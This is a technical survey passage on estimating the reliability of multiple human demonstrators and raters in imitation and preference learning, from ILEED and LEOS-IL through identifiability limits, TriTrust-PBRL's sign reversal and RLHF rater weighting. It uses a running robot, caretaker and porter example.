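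Their version estimates the value of following an adviser from the current state onwards, much as DRoP does with its running scores. For the early phase it adds a vote. The score of an action is the highest value among the advisers who recommend it, plus the values of its other supporters divided by the number of visits to the state. Say two advisers with values of 0.5 and 0.4 recommend "right" and one with a value of 0.7 recommends "left". On the first visit "right" wins by 0.9 to 0.7. By the fourth it has 0.5 + 0.4/4 = 0.6, and "left" wins. A low count thus favours the majority and a high count favours the best individual. (The formula needs positive values. If the values are negative, each extra supporter lowers an action's score.)

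Subramanian and colleagues tested their method in Pommerman, a game of planting bombs, with four advisers who each knew one skill and otherwise acted almost at random. It beat all the other methods they tried. When they added its parts one at a time to the 2019 method, the vote helped only a little with these specialists, who seldom agreed. The new way of valuing advisers helped much more.

### Estimating expertise from names alone

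Often the robot has only recordings, with no rewards and no chance to try anything. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, show that it can still learn something if it knows who made each recording. Their method, ILEED, assumes that everyone is a noisy copy of the same ideal policy π*. Demonstrator i takes action a in state s with probability

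ρ · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

Here ρ is the demonstrator's expertise in that state. At 1 the person acts ideally, and at 0 they pick at random. (For continuous actions, a lower ρ widens the spread around the ideal action.)

ILEED doesn't store a separate ρ for every person and state. It describes each state by a short list of numbers f(s), which say how much each of a few hidden skills matters there, and each person by a list ωᵢ of the same length, which says how good they are at each skill. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products and applies the sigmoid:

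ρ = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ)

Beliaev and colleagues give an example with two skills, three states and three actions. The last four columns list the probabilities of the three actions.

| Skills that matter, f(s) | Ideal policy | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 | Cloning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
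| (0, 1) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

ILEED represents the first demonstrator as (50, −1.79). In the third state, this gives ρ = σ(−1.79) = 0.14, so the model predicts the third action with probability 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86/3 = 0.4, as in the table. Behavioural cloning averages the two demonstrators and gets the first and third states wrong, while ILEED recovers the ideal policy in all three.

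ILEED finds these numbers by adjusting the policy, the state descriptions and the lists of skills together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible (joint maximum likelihood). As with the 100 simulated experts, this works because correct choices agree with each other more often than random errors do.

A consistent mistake piles up too. Suppose the caretaker always turns right at the old junction, while the porter correctly turns left 80% of the time. If "right" is the ideal action, the model explains the caretaker perfectly with ρ = 1 and writes off the porter with ρ = 0, for an average log-likelihood of −0.35 per action. If "left" is ideal, the best fit is ρ = 0 for the caretaker and 0.6 for the porter, and the average is −0.60. The first explanation fits better, so from this junction alone ILEED would learn to turn right and rate the porter as a random guesser. (Whether any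 method could do better with such data is a question about identifiability.)

### How well ILEED's estimates hold up

Beliaev and colleagues ran four sets of experiments. In three of them, they gave each demonstrator a single expertise level, ρ, for all states because making it depend on the state hadn't improved the results. In a grid game with moving obstacles, where one of ten simulated demonstrators was competent and the other nine acted almost at random, their method, ILEED, scored 0.91 and behavioral cloning scored 0.18.

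The gains on human data were smaller. Six people of varying skill had used a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across seven selections of their recordings, compared with 61.6% for a strong form of cloning. Both reached 78.0% on the full set. ILEED also sorted chess players into the right order in endgames with only kings and pawns. Its estimates for five groups, from weakest to strongest, were 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.933 and 0.933. The ranking is useful, but an agent that used these estimates as trust weights would treat all five groups almost equally.

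Only the last experiment resembles the case of the caretaker and the porter. An agent had to complete three small grid tasks in a row, and each of three simulated demonstrators had mastered one task. On the other two tasks, a demonstrator followed a trained policy with probability β and otherwise acted at random.

| β | Best demonstrator | Cloning | One weight per person | States but no names | Full ILEED |
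|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

When the demonstrators were extreme specialists, giving each person a separate weight in each state did far better than giving each person a single weight. The advantage shrank quickly as the demonstrators became less specialized. At β = 0.5, which the table leaves out, ILEED scored 0.86 and the best demonstrator scored 0.90.

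The set-up also helped because a demonstrator who failed one task still went on to the next, so all three left recordings in all three tasks. Real recordings might have gaps. A caretaker who never enters the north wing leaves no recordings there. ILEED will still produce a ρ for the caretaker in the north wing, but only by assuming that the skills needed there are the ones seen in the south. Beliaev and colleagues concede that good state descriptions are hard to learn when the demonstrators haven't fully explored the states. They also haven't checked the estimated ρ against the true expertise in tasks where expertise varies from state to state, so the scores above show that the policy improved but not whether the weights were right.

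An agent can ask several people what to do in the same state instead of waiting for their demonstrations to overlap. *CrowdMAPS* (2026) used a web page to collect several actions per state for robot-arm tasks from 47 people, more than half of whom had no robotics experience. A typical answer took about 10 seconds.

### Adjusting the weights with a few rankings

A small amount of outside evidence can replace assumptions about how people err. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives every recorded action its own trust weight β, which it calls "confidence". The weight does not depend on who made the recording. The *inner loss* measures how well the agent imitates the weighted recordings. The *outer loss* measures how good the resulting behavior is and is used to adjust the weights.

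In each round, the agent first calculates where one training step with the current weights would take it, without taking that step. It then changes each weight in the direction that would lower the outer loss at that point, and takes the real training step with the new weights. In effect, a recorded action gains weight if imitating it moves the agent in a direction that also lowers the outer loss.

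The outer loss needs something to measure quality against, and Zhang and colleagues use a partial ranking. Someone has to put a few complete recordings in order, from the highest total reward to the lowest. Nobody has to say by how much one is better, or which moves in it were mistakes. The imitation algorithm they chose infers a reward function as it learns, and the outer loss is zero for every ranked pair that this function puts in the right order. (The algorithm also has to run its policy in the environment, though it never sees the true reward.)

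Most of the experiments used a ranking of 5% of 200 recordings, or ten recordings and 45 pairs. In Reacher, where a simulated arm has to touch a target, the agent scored −7.8, compared with −23.1 for the best rival and −4.3 for an ideal policy. The advantage was also statistically significant on a real robot arm that had to carry a bottle around an obstacle. It was not significant in a simulation of that arm (p = 0.10) or with a four-legged walker called Ant (p = 0.14), but in Ant it became significant once the experimenters removed all the optimal demonstrations.

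When they varied the number of rankings in Reacher, two ranked recordings did almost as well as 200, with scores of −8.0 and −7.8. A single comparison can't contain enough information to set thousands of separate weights. The likelier explanation is that the good and bad recordings, which came from five stages of one training run, already fell into recognisable kinds, and the comparison only had to indicate which kind was better. Messier recordings might need many more. The experimenters also took their rankings from the true rewards. A caretaker who ranked the robot's trips would bring the old belief about the door into the ranking, and the outer loss would push the weights towards it. (Errors in people's comparisons are a subject of their own in preference learning.)

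### An overall skill and a score for each action

The most recent of these methods, from *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), estimates the reliability of both demonstrators and their individual actions. It assumes that every recorded step comes from either a good policy or a bad one. Each demonstrator has an overall skill α, the share of their steps that come from the good policy. Each action in each state has a score, the probability that it is a good step.

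The method, LEOS-IL, starts by training a network to predict who took each step. Suppose two people supply equally many steps, and their skills are 0.9 and 0.1. There is then a 90% chance that a good step came from the first person, and a 10% chance that a bad one did. So once the agent knows the skills, it can convert a prediction about who acted into a score for the action. With skills of 0.15 and 0.05, the probabilities are 75% and 47%, so the signal is weaker but still usable, and there is no signal if the skills are equal.

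The agent doesn't know how skilled each person is, so it begins with random guesses. It uses these guesses to score each step, sets each person's skill to the share of their steps that score above one half, and repeats. It starts again if the skills come out nearly identical. It can also end up with good and bad swapped, so an expert has to judge a few individual steps. Pan and colleagues used five such judgments in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well.

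In the second stage, the agent practises in the environment, using the scores as its reward. It treats its own early attempts as examples of bad steps, which refines the scores, and keeps revising its list of the best recorded steps until the list stops changing.

The tests used four simulated bodies that had to run, walk or swim. Six demonstrators provided 5,000 steps each. When the demonstrators' skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, LEOS-IL scored at least twice as high as any rival method in all four tasks. The next table gives the scores for skills between 0.05 and 0.15, where only a tenth of the data was good. The last column shows GAIL, a standard imitation algorithm, trained on only the good steps.

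| Task | ILEED | Best rival | LEOS-IL | GAIL on good steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,377 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,768 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 34 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 605 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

These gains are large for data that is mostly bad, and they depended on the second stage. In Ant, the first stage ranked the six demonstrators correctly but estimated their skills at 0.15 to 0.25. Only 52% of the steps it labelled good were actually good, compared with 98% after the second stage. Without the revision of the list, the score in Ant fell to 3,316.

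The comparison with ILEED is less informative than it looks, because ILEED learned from the recordings alone, while LEOS-IL also practised for about three million steps. ILEED also assumes that mistakes are random, but the bad steps came from a half-trained policy, which makes the same mistakes repeatedly. Pan and colleagues also blame ILEED's dependence on evenly covered states, which they say biases its estimates when data are sparse, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

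LEOS-IL also needs more information than one expert answer. The user must set the length of its list of best steps, and the experimenters set it to match the true share of good data. In Ant, with a tenth of the data good, a list of 10% scored 5,932, compared with 3,663 for 15% and 1,757 for 20%. A list of 5% did almost as well as the correct one, so a user who doesn't know the share is better off guessing low.

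A more basic problem is that the model scores an action the same whoever took it and gives each person the same skill in every state. It therefore cannot represent the difference between the caretaker and the porter, who have the same overall skill but are reliable in different places. Suppose the random start rates the caretaker higher. Moves typical of the caretaker then get high scores. Those moves are correct in the south wing but wrong in the north wing, where the caretaker makes five times as many mistakes as the porter. An expert answer that swapped good and bad would only move the errors to the south wing. LEOS-IL can still detect a mistake that someone makes every time, provided that less skilled people make it more often than skilled ones.

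### How fine a weight the data can support

The methods trade different kinds of evidence for different kinds of weight.

| Method | Evidence it needs about quality | Practice in the environment | What gets a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level Q-learning | The reward for each of the agent's steps | Yes | Each person in each state |
| ILEED | None, but it must know who made each recording | No | Each person in each state, through shared skills |
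| Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning | A ranking of at least two recordings | Yes, without rewards | Each recorded action |
| LEOS-IL | One to five expert answers and a rough share of good data, plus names | Yes, without rewards | Each person overall, and each action in each state |

A single weight per person is sometimes the right choice. *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2020) considers people who want different things, such as drivers who care more about speed or more about safety. The method estimates each person's goal from rewards attached to the recordings, then weights the people to bring their combined goal as close as possible to the agent's, with a penalty for uncertain estimates. If two people's estimated goals both match the agent's but one estimate is three times as uncertain, that person gets a weight of 0.25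 and the other gets 0.75.

For skill, the best level of detail depends on how much evidence supports each weight. Suppose the building has 50 junctions, 25 in each wing, and the robot can check two of each person's answers at every junction. It then follows whoever has the better record and tosses a coin if the records are equal. The table shows how often the robot will be right. In the last column, the caretaker is right 80% of the time everywhere and the porter 60%.

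| The robot keeps a record for | Checks per record | Each person knows one wing | Caretaker better everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | 100 | 70% | 80% |
| Each person in each wing | 50 | 90% | 80% |
| Each person at each junction | 2 | 82% | 73% |

The finest-grained records lose 8 percentage points in the first case and 7 in the second, because after two checks the worse person often looks at least as good as the better one. If skill doesn't vary between states, these records do worse than a single record per person. That may be why letting expertise depend on the state didn't help ILEED in three of its four experiments.

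The records by wing do well in both cases because each one pools many similar junctions. ILEED's hidden skills serve the same purpose. With 20 demonstrators and 1,000 states, a separate weight for each pair would require 20,000 numbers, while two skills require 2,040. They require even fewer if a network computes each state's description from what the robot can see there. But the robot has to find the right grouping. If it kept records by floor, and half of each floor lay in each wing, each record would be based on 50 checks, but the robot would still be right only 70% of the time.

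## Can reliability be inferred when nothing checks the answers?

At the old junction, the caretaker always turns right and the porter turns left 80% of the time. From those recordings alone, ILEED would infer that right is the better turn and that the porter guesses. No other method would be guaranteed to do better, because the same recordings could arise in two ways. If right is better, the caretaker is excellent and the porter is usually wrong. If left is better, the porter is usually right and the caretaker makes the same mistake every time. Another year of recordings would make the percentages more precise but would still fit both explanations equally well.

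This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that no amount of the same data could single out one answer. At the junction, the robot can resolve this by driving down both corridors and adding up its rewards, but it has no way to check the caretaker's remark about which corridor visitors find more pleasant.

### One walk, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They model a person as a reward function R, which contains the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into behaviour and so contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

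The setting favors the robot, which already knows what the caretaker would do in every state and how the building works. The robot would learn nothing new from further observation, yet at least five explanations still fit the caretaker's walk.

| What the caretaker wants | How the caretaker chooses |
|---|---|
| To arrive quickly | Plans well, but with a false belief about a door |
| To arrive as late as possible | Plans so badly that the result is the same walk |
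| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed routine |
| To make each of these turns for its own sake | Takes whatever is most rewarding right now |
| To avoid each of these turns | Takes whatever is least rewarding right now |

There are many more, because every reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed behaviour.

Acting on the wrong explanation can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever the robot does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose one corridor is worth +1 and the other −1, and the robot can't tell which is which. If it always goes left, it risks a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, the lowest any policy can guarantee.

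Economists face the same difficulty when they infer people's preferences from their choices. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, behaviour alone does not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience together, but knowing the rewards makes the beliefs easier to identify. If the robot knew that the caretaker wanted the shortest route, the right turn would reveal a false belief about the left corridor. If it knew instead that the caretaker had heard about the door, the turn would show that the caretaker liked the right corridor.

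If the robot knew the planner, most of the difficulty would disappear. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), it could then recover the reward up to a "state-dependent potential", which is roughly a bonus added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves. Such bonuses don't change which actions are best.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation. Given any correct explanation, a program can compute the caretaker's behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. With the behaviour in hand, it needs only a few more lines to write down a caretaker who follows a routine, or who likes or dislikes each turn for its own sake. These odd explanations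 are therefore never much longer than the simplest one there is. Reversing an explanation is also cheap, because two minus signs turn a caretaker who wants to arrive quickly into one who wants to arrive late. (One could invent a programming language in which the true explanation is a single character, but in ordinary languages all these operations are short.)

They also argue that the true explanation is much longer than the odd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, a full account of a person would have to include that an irrelevant number can change how much they will pay for something, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

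This second half of the argument is weaker, and they call it a conjecture. A long explanation can be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. If people act as they do because of their goals and biases, a program that reproduces everything they do may have to contain those goals and biases. The argument also seems to prove too much, since any history of the universe fits a "law" that merely recites it, and physicists don't conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

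The objection does not rule out the reversed explanation, though. A planner that maximises a reward and a planner that minimises a cost take about equally long to write down. Which is slightly shorter depends on the notation, so the robot would be choosing between opposite goals based on a programming convention.

If the robot asked the caretaker, the answer would be one more piece of behaviour to interpret, and the caretaker would sincerely say that the right corridor is shorter. To learn from the answer, the robot needs an assumption about when people are honest and well informed. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they express beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. The two researchers conclude that people must share some of them, since people often agree about one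 another's goals and mistakes.

### What one extra assumption adds

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out some strange planners but still allows the full reversal, in which the person minimises the opposite reward in every task. So they tried adding one of two further assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that the agent knows the person's true reward in some of the tasks.

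The tests used 8,000 demonstrations in small grid worlds with simulated demonstrators. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged risks. The table shows the share of available reward an agent earned when it planned with the reward it had inferred, averaged over 12 kinds of demonstrator.

| What the agent assumed | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator plans perfectly | 67% |
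| The demonstrator makes only random slips | 80% |
| The planner is unknown, but 7,000 tasks have known rewards | 90% |
| The planner is unknown, but close to optimal | 86% |
| The planner is unknown | 3% |

The agent with no extra assumption learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, but it predicted their actions very well. In new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from a near-optimal planner. A robot that chose between explanations by how well they predict people would have picked the one that reveals almost nothing about what people want.

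A good model of the planner can do better than these numbers. The agents used a neural network as an approximate planner, and with an optimal demonstrator both successful versions earned about 86 or 87% of the reward. An exact model of that demonstrator earned 98%. But the same model earned only 9% when the demonstrator's choices were noisy, because it then assumed the wrong planner.

### The exact reversal in TriTrust-PBRL

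The same ambiguity appears in a much smaller model when several people compare pairs of recorded routes and an agent has to learn both what makes a route good and whom to believe. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, introduced a method for this called TriTrust-PBRL. (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from such comparisons.) It gives each expert k a single trust value αₖ, and assumes that

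P(expert k prefers route i to route j) = σ(αₖ · [R(i) − R(j)])

where σ is the sigmoid and R is the learned reward of a route. The trust works like a rationality parameter that can go below zero. A positive value means that the expert tends to prefer the better route, zero means a coin toss, and a negative value means that the expert tends to prefer the worse one. The agent can then use a reversed expert's answers by turning them round.

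The prediction depends only on trust multiplied by the difference in reward. If the trust is +1 and route i is better by 2, the probability is σ(2), or 0.88. If the trust is −1 and route i is worse by 2, the minus signs cancel and the probability is again 0.88. Reversing the sign of every trust value and every reward difference therefore leaves all the predictions unchanged, but an agent that acts on the reversed reward will choose the worst routes.

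Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, this reversal is the only serious ambiguity. If two sets of rewards and trust values give the same predictions, then for some constants a ≠ 0 and b

R′ = a · R + b and αₖ′ = αₖ / a

The constant b cancels in every comparison, so it has no effect. The method also divides all trust values by the largest absolute value among them, so a can only be 1 or −1.

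One condition is that the comparisons connect all the routes, directly or through other routes. The other is that shared comparisons connect all the experts with nonzero trust, directly or through other experts. Two experts are directly connected if both have judged the same pair of routes and those routes differ in reward.

To see why the second condition matters, suppose the caretaker compares routes A and B, and the porter compares B and C. The routes are connected, but the two people have no pair in common. The robot can reverse the signs of both the porter's trust and the difference between B and C without changing how it interprets the caretaker's answers. It therefore has two independent signs to determine instead of one.

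*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) does obtain a unique answer for rewards and rationality together, in a model of two-player games. It assumes that the overall size of the reward parameters is known and that play is varied enough and not uniformly random. The model must also exclude negative rationality, because the same double reversal would otherwise produce a second answer.

### How the majority decides

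The starting point of training has to determine the sign, because the data can't. TriTrust-PBRL starts with equal trust in every expert and a reward of zero for every route. All its predictions are then 0.5, so each answer has equal influence on the first update to the reward. If three experts prefer one route and one prefers the other, the update favors the majority's choice.

The trust values then begin to separate. Suppose the learned difference between two routes has reached 1 and an expert's trust is 1, so the model expects agreement with probability 0.73. Agreeing pushes the expert's trust up with a force of 0.27, and disagreeing pushes it down with a force of 0.73. If the expert agrees about as often as the model expects, their trust stays about the same. If they consistently disagree, it drops below zero, and their answers then count in reverse and reinforce the majority's ranking.

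Hosseini and colleagues tested this with simulated experts and a known true reward. They compared the stabilised version with one that started from a large random reward, repeating the comparison with 200 different random seeds. They counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one.

| Experts | Large random start | Stabilised start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 18% | 100% |
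| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

With three reliable experts and one reversed, the stabilised version learned trust values of about 0.84 for the reliable experts and −0.84 for the reversed one. When the reversed experts outnumbered the reliable one, they received positive trust and the reliable expert received negative trust. The trust values separated there too, so a clear separation is no evidence that the robot has the right sign.

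With a random start, the method tended to side against the majority, although picking a direction by chance would make it right about half the time. The published settings may explain this. Raw trust starts at only 0.01, and dividing by the largest trust makes the first trust updates about a hundred times larger. A large random reward produces confident predictions that match no expert's answers, which lowers everyone's trust. By a rough calculation, assuming plain gradient descent, the first update lowers it by about 0.05, enough to push every expert's trust below zero. The reward would then start learning the opposite of what the majority prefers. With a starting reward about a third as large, the same update would lower trust by only about 0.007, too little to change its sign. This fits a further experiment, in which the method was right at least 92% of the time with starting rewards up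 to that size, as long as reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, guessing and reversed experts in a group of ten, with 100 seeds each. When reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, the stabilised version was right in about 99% of runs, compared with 57% for the large random start. The stabilised version was right about half the time when the two groups were tied, and it learned the reversed reward when reversed experts outnumbered reliable ones. The "reliable-majority condition" therefore compares the number of reliable experts with the number of reversed ones. Experts who guess hardly affect whether the learned reward is correct or reversed, although a large number of them can make the result less clear near a tie.

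### From trust values to better policies

The next experiments put TriTrust-PBRL inside PEBBLE, an algorithm that alternates between learning a reward from comparisons and training a policy on it, and that normally weights all experts equally. In Sweep-Into, a simulated robot arm has to sweep an object into a hole. With three reliable experts and one reversed expert, TriTrust-PBRL reached about 85% success, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME, which looks for individual mislabelled comparisons, levelled off at about half of TriTrust-PBRL's rate, and PEBBLE alone stayed near zero. In Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best competing method scored 570.

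The margins were smaller when the fourth expert guessed instead of reversing every judgement. RIME was also at a disadvantage, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge, because its designers did not intend it for experts who consistently reverse their judgements. A fairer comparison used a model that learns each expert's probability of answering correctly, so it can also represent reversal. In a walking task, this model levelled off at about 850 and fell to 700 near the end, while TriTrust-PBRL stayed at about 950.

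A reversed expert, who is always wrong, can also be more useful than one who guesses. With 500 comparisons in the walking task, a mixture of two reliable experts, two guessers and one reversed expert scored 533. Replacing the reversed expert with a third guesser lowered the score to 263. The same pattern appeared in three of the four pairs of mixtures that allowed this test, but it faded as the number of comparisons grew. When reversed experts dominated, more comparisons did not bring the usual improvement.

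The theorem doesn't cover any of these policy experiments, because each expert judged a private set of pairs, which left out the required links between experts. A shared neural network connected the experts instead, since learning from one expert's answers also changed the predicted rewards of routes that others had judged. This evidently worked with simulated experts who all had the same reward in mind, but it is unclear how well it would work for people who see very different parts of a building.

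A single trust value also suits only experts whose answers are reversed everywhere. In one test, an expert who reversed half of their answers at random ended with a trust value near zero. With a quarter reversed, the value was slightly positive. The caretaker, who is right in the south wing and wrong at the junction, would get a trust value averaged across both places, and the robot would still accept the wrong answer at the junction.

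### A separate reversal for every state

Letting trust vary by state, the obvious improvement that Hosseini and colleagues leave to future work, makes the sign problem much worse. If the trust in each person can take any value at each junction, the robot can reverse everyone's trust at one junction, along with the difference between its two corridors, without changing any other junction. With 50 junctions, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations of signs, about a million billion, and all of them fit the answers equally well.

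Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a related result about people who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. In the model, the log-odds of a person's choice are

η + β · Δ

where Δ is the true difference in value, β is how closely the person attended to it, and η is a habit, such as picking whichever option comes first. If η can vary freely between comparisons, any set of rewards fits the data. Even without such habits, a freely varying β leaves the sizes of the differences open. If 73% of people prefer the right corridor, for example, the log-odds are about 1. This could mean a difference of 1 and a β of 1, or a difference of 10 that most people barely noticed, with a β of 0.1. Xing doesn't allow β to be negative, so the direction is still fixed in that case. With signed trust it isn't, because a difference of −1 and a β of −1 fit just as well.

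Starting from equal trust would no longer solve the problem either, because the majority would have to be right at every junction separately. Suppose five advisers are each reliable at 80% of the junctions and reversed at the rest, independently of one another. At least three of them will be reversed at 5.8% of the junctions, or about three in 50, and the chance that the majority is right at all 50 is only 5%. A robot with one trust value per person would usually get those three junctions wrong as well, but it would also predict the advisers' answers poorly there, which would be a warning. A robot with a separate trust value for every junction could treat the reliable minority as reversed and fit the answers perfectly, so it would get no such warning.

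Grouping the states leaves fewer signs to determine. If trust varies only between the two wings, there are four combinations of signs instead of 2⁵⁰, and one reliable check in each wing can determine which is correct. ILEED instead avoids the reversal by restricting expertise to values from 0 to 1, so it cannot be negative. That is also an assumption about people, and it means ILEED can only attribute the caretaker's consistency at the old junction to skill or chance.

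### What can serve as an outside check

All the ways out add something that the guidance itself doesn't contain.

| Outside check | What the robot has to assume | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | The reward measures what the person is judging | No reward bears on the question, or a trial is too dangerous |
| A few verified labels | The verifier is right, and people do as well on other questions | The verifier shares the mistake, or checks only easy questions |
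| Tasks with known answers | People make the same kinds of mistakes in new tasks | A new task brings out a different bias |
| Known credentials | The person's record applies here and now | The record comes from another wing or an earlier layout |
| A reliable majority | Reliable people outnumber reversed ones | Most people share a false belief |

The agent's own reward is the strongest check where it exists, because the robot can collect as much of it as it needs.

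Very few verified labels may be needed. With one trust value per person, TriTrust-PBRL's theorem leaves only two candidate rankings, one the reverse of the other, so a single comparison from a perfect verifier would decide between them. If the verifier is right 90% of the time, one label gives odds of 9 to 1, and three labels that agree give 729 to 1. This assumes that the verifier's errors are independent and that the learned ranking is correct apart from its direction. A robot could let the majority choose a direction and then use a few such labels to confirm it. But if the verifier shares the majority's mistake, like a colleague who also thinks the door is still there, more labels will only make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

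*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that a few checks can be enough to find reliable raters even when most raters are unreliable and work together. Without any checks, dishonest raters could copy the honest raters' pattern of answers with the items shuffled, and nothing in the ratings would distinguish the two groups. The method looks for large groups of raters who agree. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size, and the person running the study can rate a few items and pick the group that best matches those ratings. The number of items to check doesn't grow with the number of raters. The proof requires that reliable raters make independent errors and rank the items roughly as the person running the study would. That person rates items only after everyone else has finished, so the dishonest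 raters can't prepare for the check.

Steinhardt and colleagues prefer this to the usual practice of mixing in questions with known answers. A task such as translating a paragraph has many good answers, so there may be no single correct one to compare a response with.

An agent could learn what a person's mistakes look like from whole tasks with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on 1,280 simulated robot tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. The network learned to predict a new task's reward from its demonstrations, even when the demonstrator never did the task. In one test, the robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations showed only an arm reaching towards the goal. Policies trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance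 to the goal, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress.

The network also learned from demonstrators who always reached for the wrong place, as long as the wrong place revealed the right one. If the caretaker always pointed to the mirror image of the destination, the network could learn to reflect it back. But the method assumes that demonstrations come from the same distribution in training and in use, and Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks. The labels also have to cover the states the new policy will visit. Where they didn't, Schwarzer and colleagues found that the network sometimes inferred rewards that a policy could exploit without doing the task. This check can also require a lot of data. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the method made almost no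 progress on a harder version of the pick-and-place test.

Credentials require no new data from the robot. Hosseini and colleagues note that some methods for choosing which teacher to ask assume that each teacher's rationality is already known. But someone must have measured it, so a credential is the result of an earlier outside check. The caretaker's years of experience are a good credential for the south wing but an outdated one for the junction.

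Assuming that most people are reliable is the simplest option and often a reasonable one, since most people who answer a question about a building they know are trying to help. But no one can tell from the answers alone when the assumption is false. It also requires that everyone have the same goal. Suppose most visitors like the bright corridors, but one has migraines and chooses the dark corridor at every junction. TriTrust-PBRL would give that visitor a negative trust value and count each request for a dark corridor as a vote for a bright one. Hosseini and colleagues themselves warn about this, because reversing a dissenter's answers makes sense only if the disagreement is a mistake.

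## How do trust weights change what is learned from human preferences?

Suppose four people compare two routes for the robot. Three prefer route B and one prefers route A. A robot that counts everyone equally will learn that B is better, but one that gives a much higher trust weight to the person who prefers A will learn that A is better. If the robot has no reward of its own to check against, it will act on whichever conclusion the weights produced.

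Most language models learn under the same conditions, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of behaviours, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the rewards it assigns. Most systems predict a choice with the same formula as TriTrust-PBRL, σ(β · [R(i) − R(j)]), but use a single rationality parameter β (λ in the first section) for everyone. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point out that three well-known language-model projects used a single β even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37% of the time. A more realistic model lets β depend on the person and the question.

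### What one label is worth

Suppose the robot knows that route A is either better than B by 1 or worse by 1. A person says "A" with probability σ(β) in the first case and σ(−β) in the second. The ratio of these probabilities is e^β, so the label adds β to the log-odds that A is better.

One label for A with β = 2 therefore outweighs three labels for B with β = 0.2. The three labels subtract only 0.6 from 2, which leaves log-odds of 1.4, or odds of about 4 to 1 for A. If the robot assumed β = 1 for all four people, the odds would be 7.4 to 1 for B.

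Using a single β for all judges also distorts the estimated differences between routes. Suppose half the judges have β = 2 and half have β = 0.2. About 72% of them will prefer a route that is better by 1, and 84% will prefer one that is better by 4. A model with one β would estimate the larger difference to be only 1.8 times the smaller one. Its estimates would then favor a route certain to be worth 1 over one with a 40% chance of being worth 4 and otherwise worth nothing, although the second route is worth 1.6 on average. More labels wouldn't help, because no single β fits both percentages.

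### Specialists on the same panel

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, were the first to state this problem for RLHF. They give each simulated teacher a speciality and let β fall off around it in a bell curve:

β(i, j) = exp(−‖b · ([g(i), g(j)] − c)‖²)

Here g describes a behaviour by one or more features, c is the centre of the speciality and b sets how narrow it is. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, without which teachers would become more expert the further they got from their speciality.)

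Some questions are outside everyone's speciality. The caretaker can compare two routes in the south wing and the porter can compare two in the north wing, but neither is much use for comparing a southern route with a northern one.

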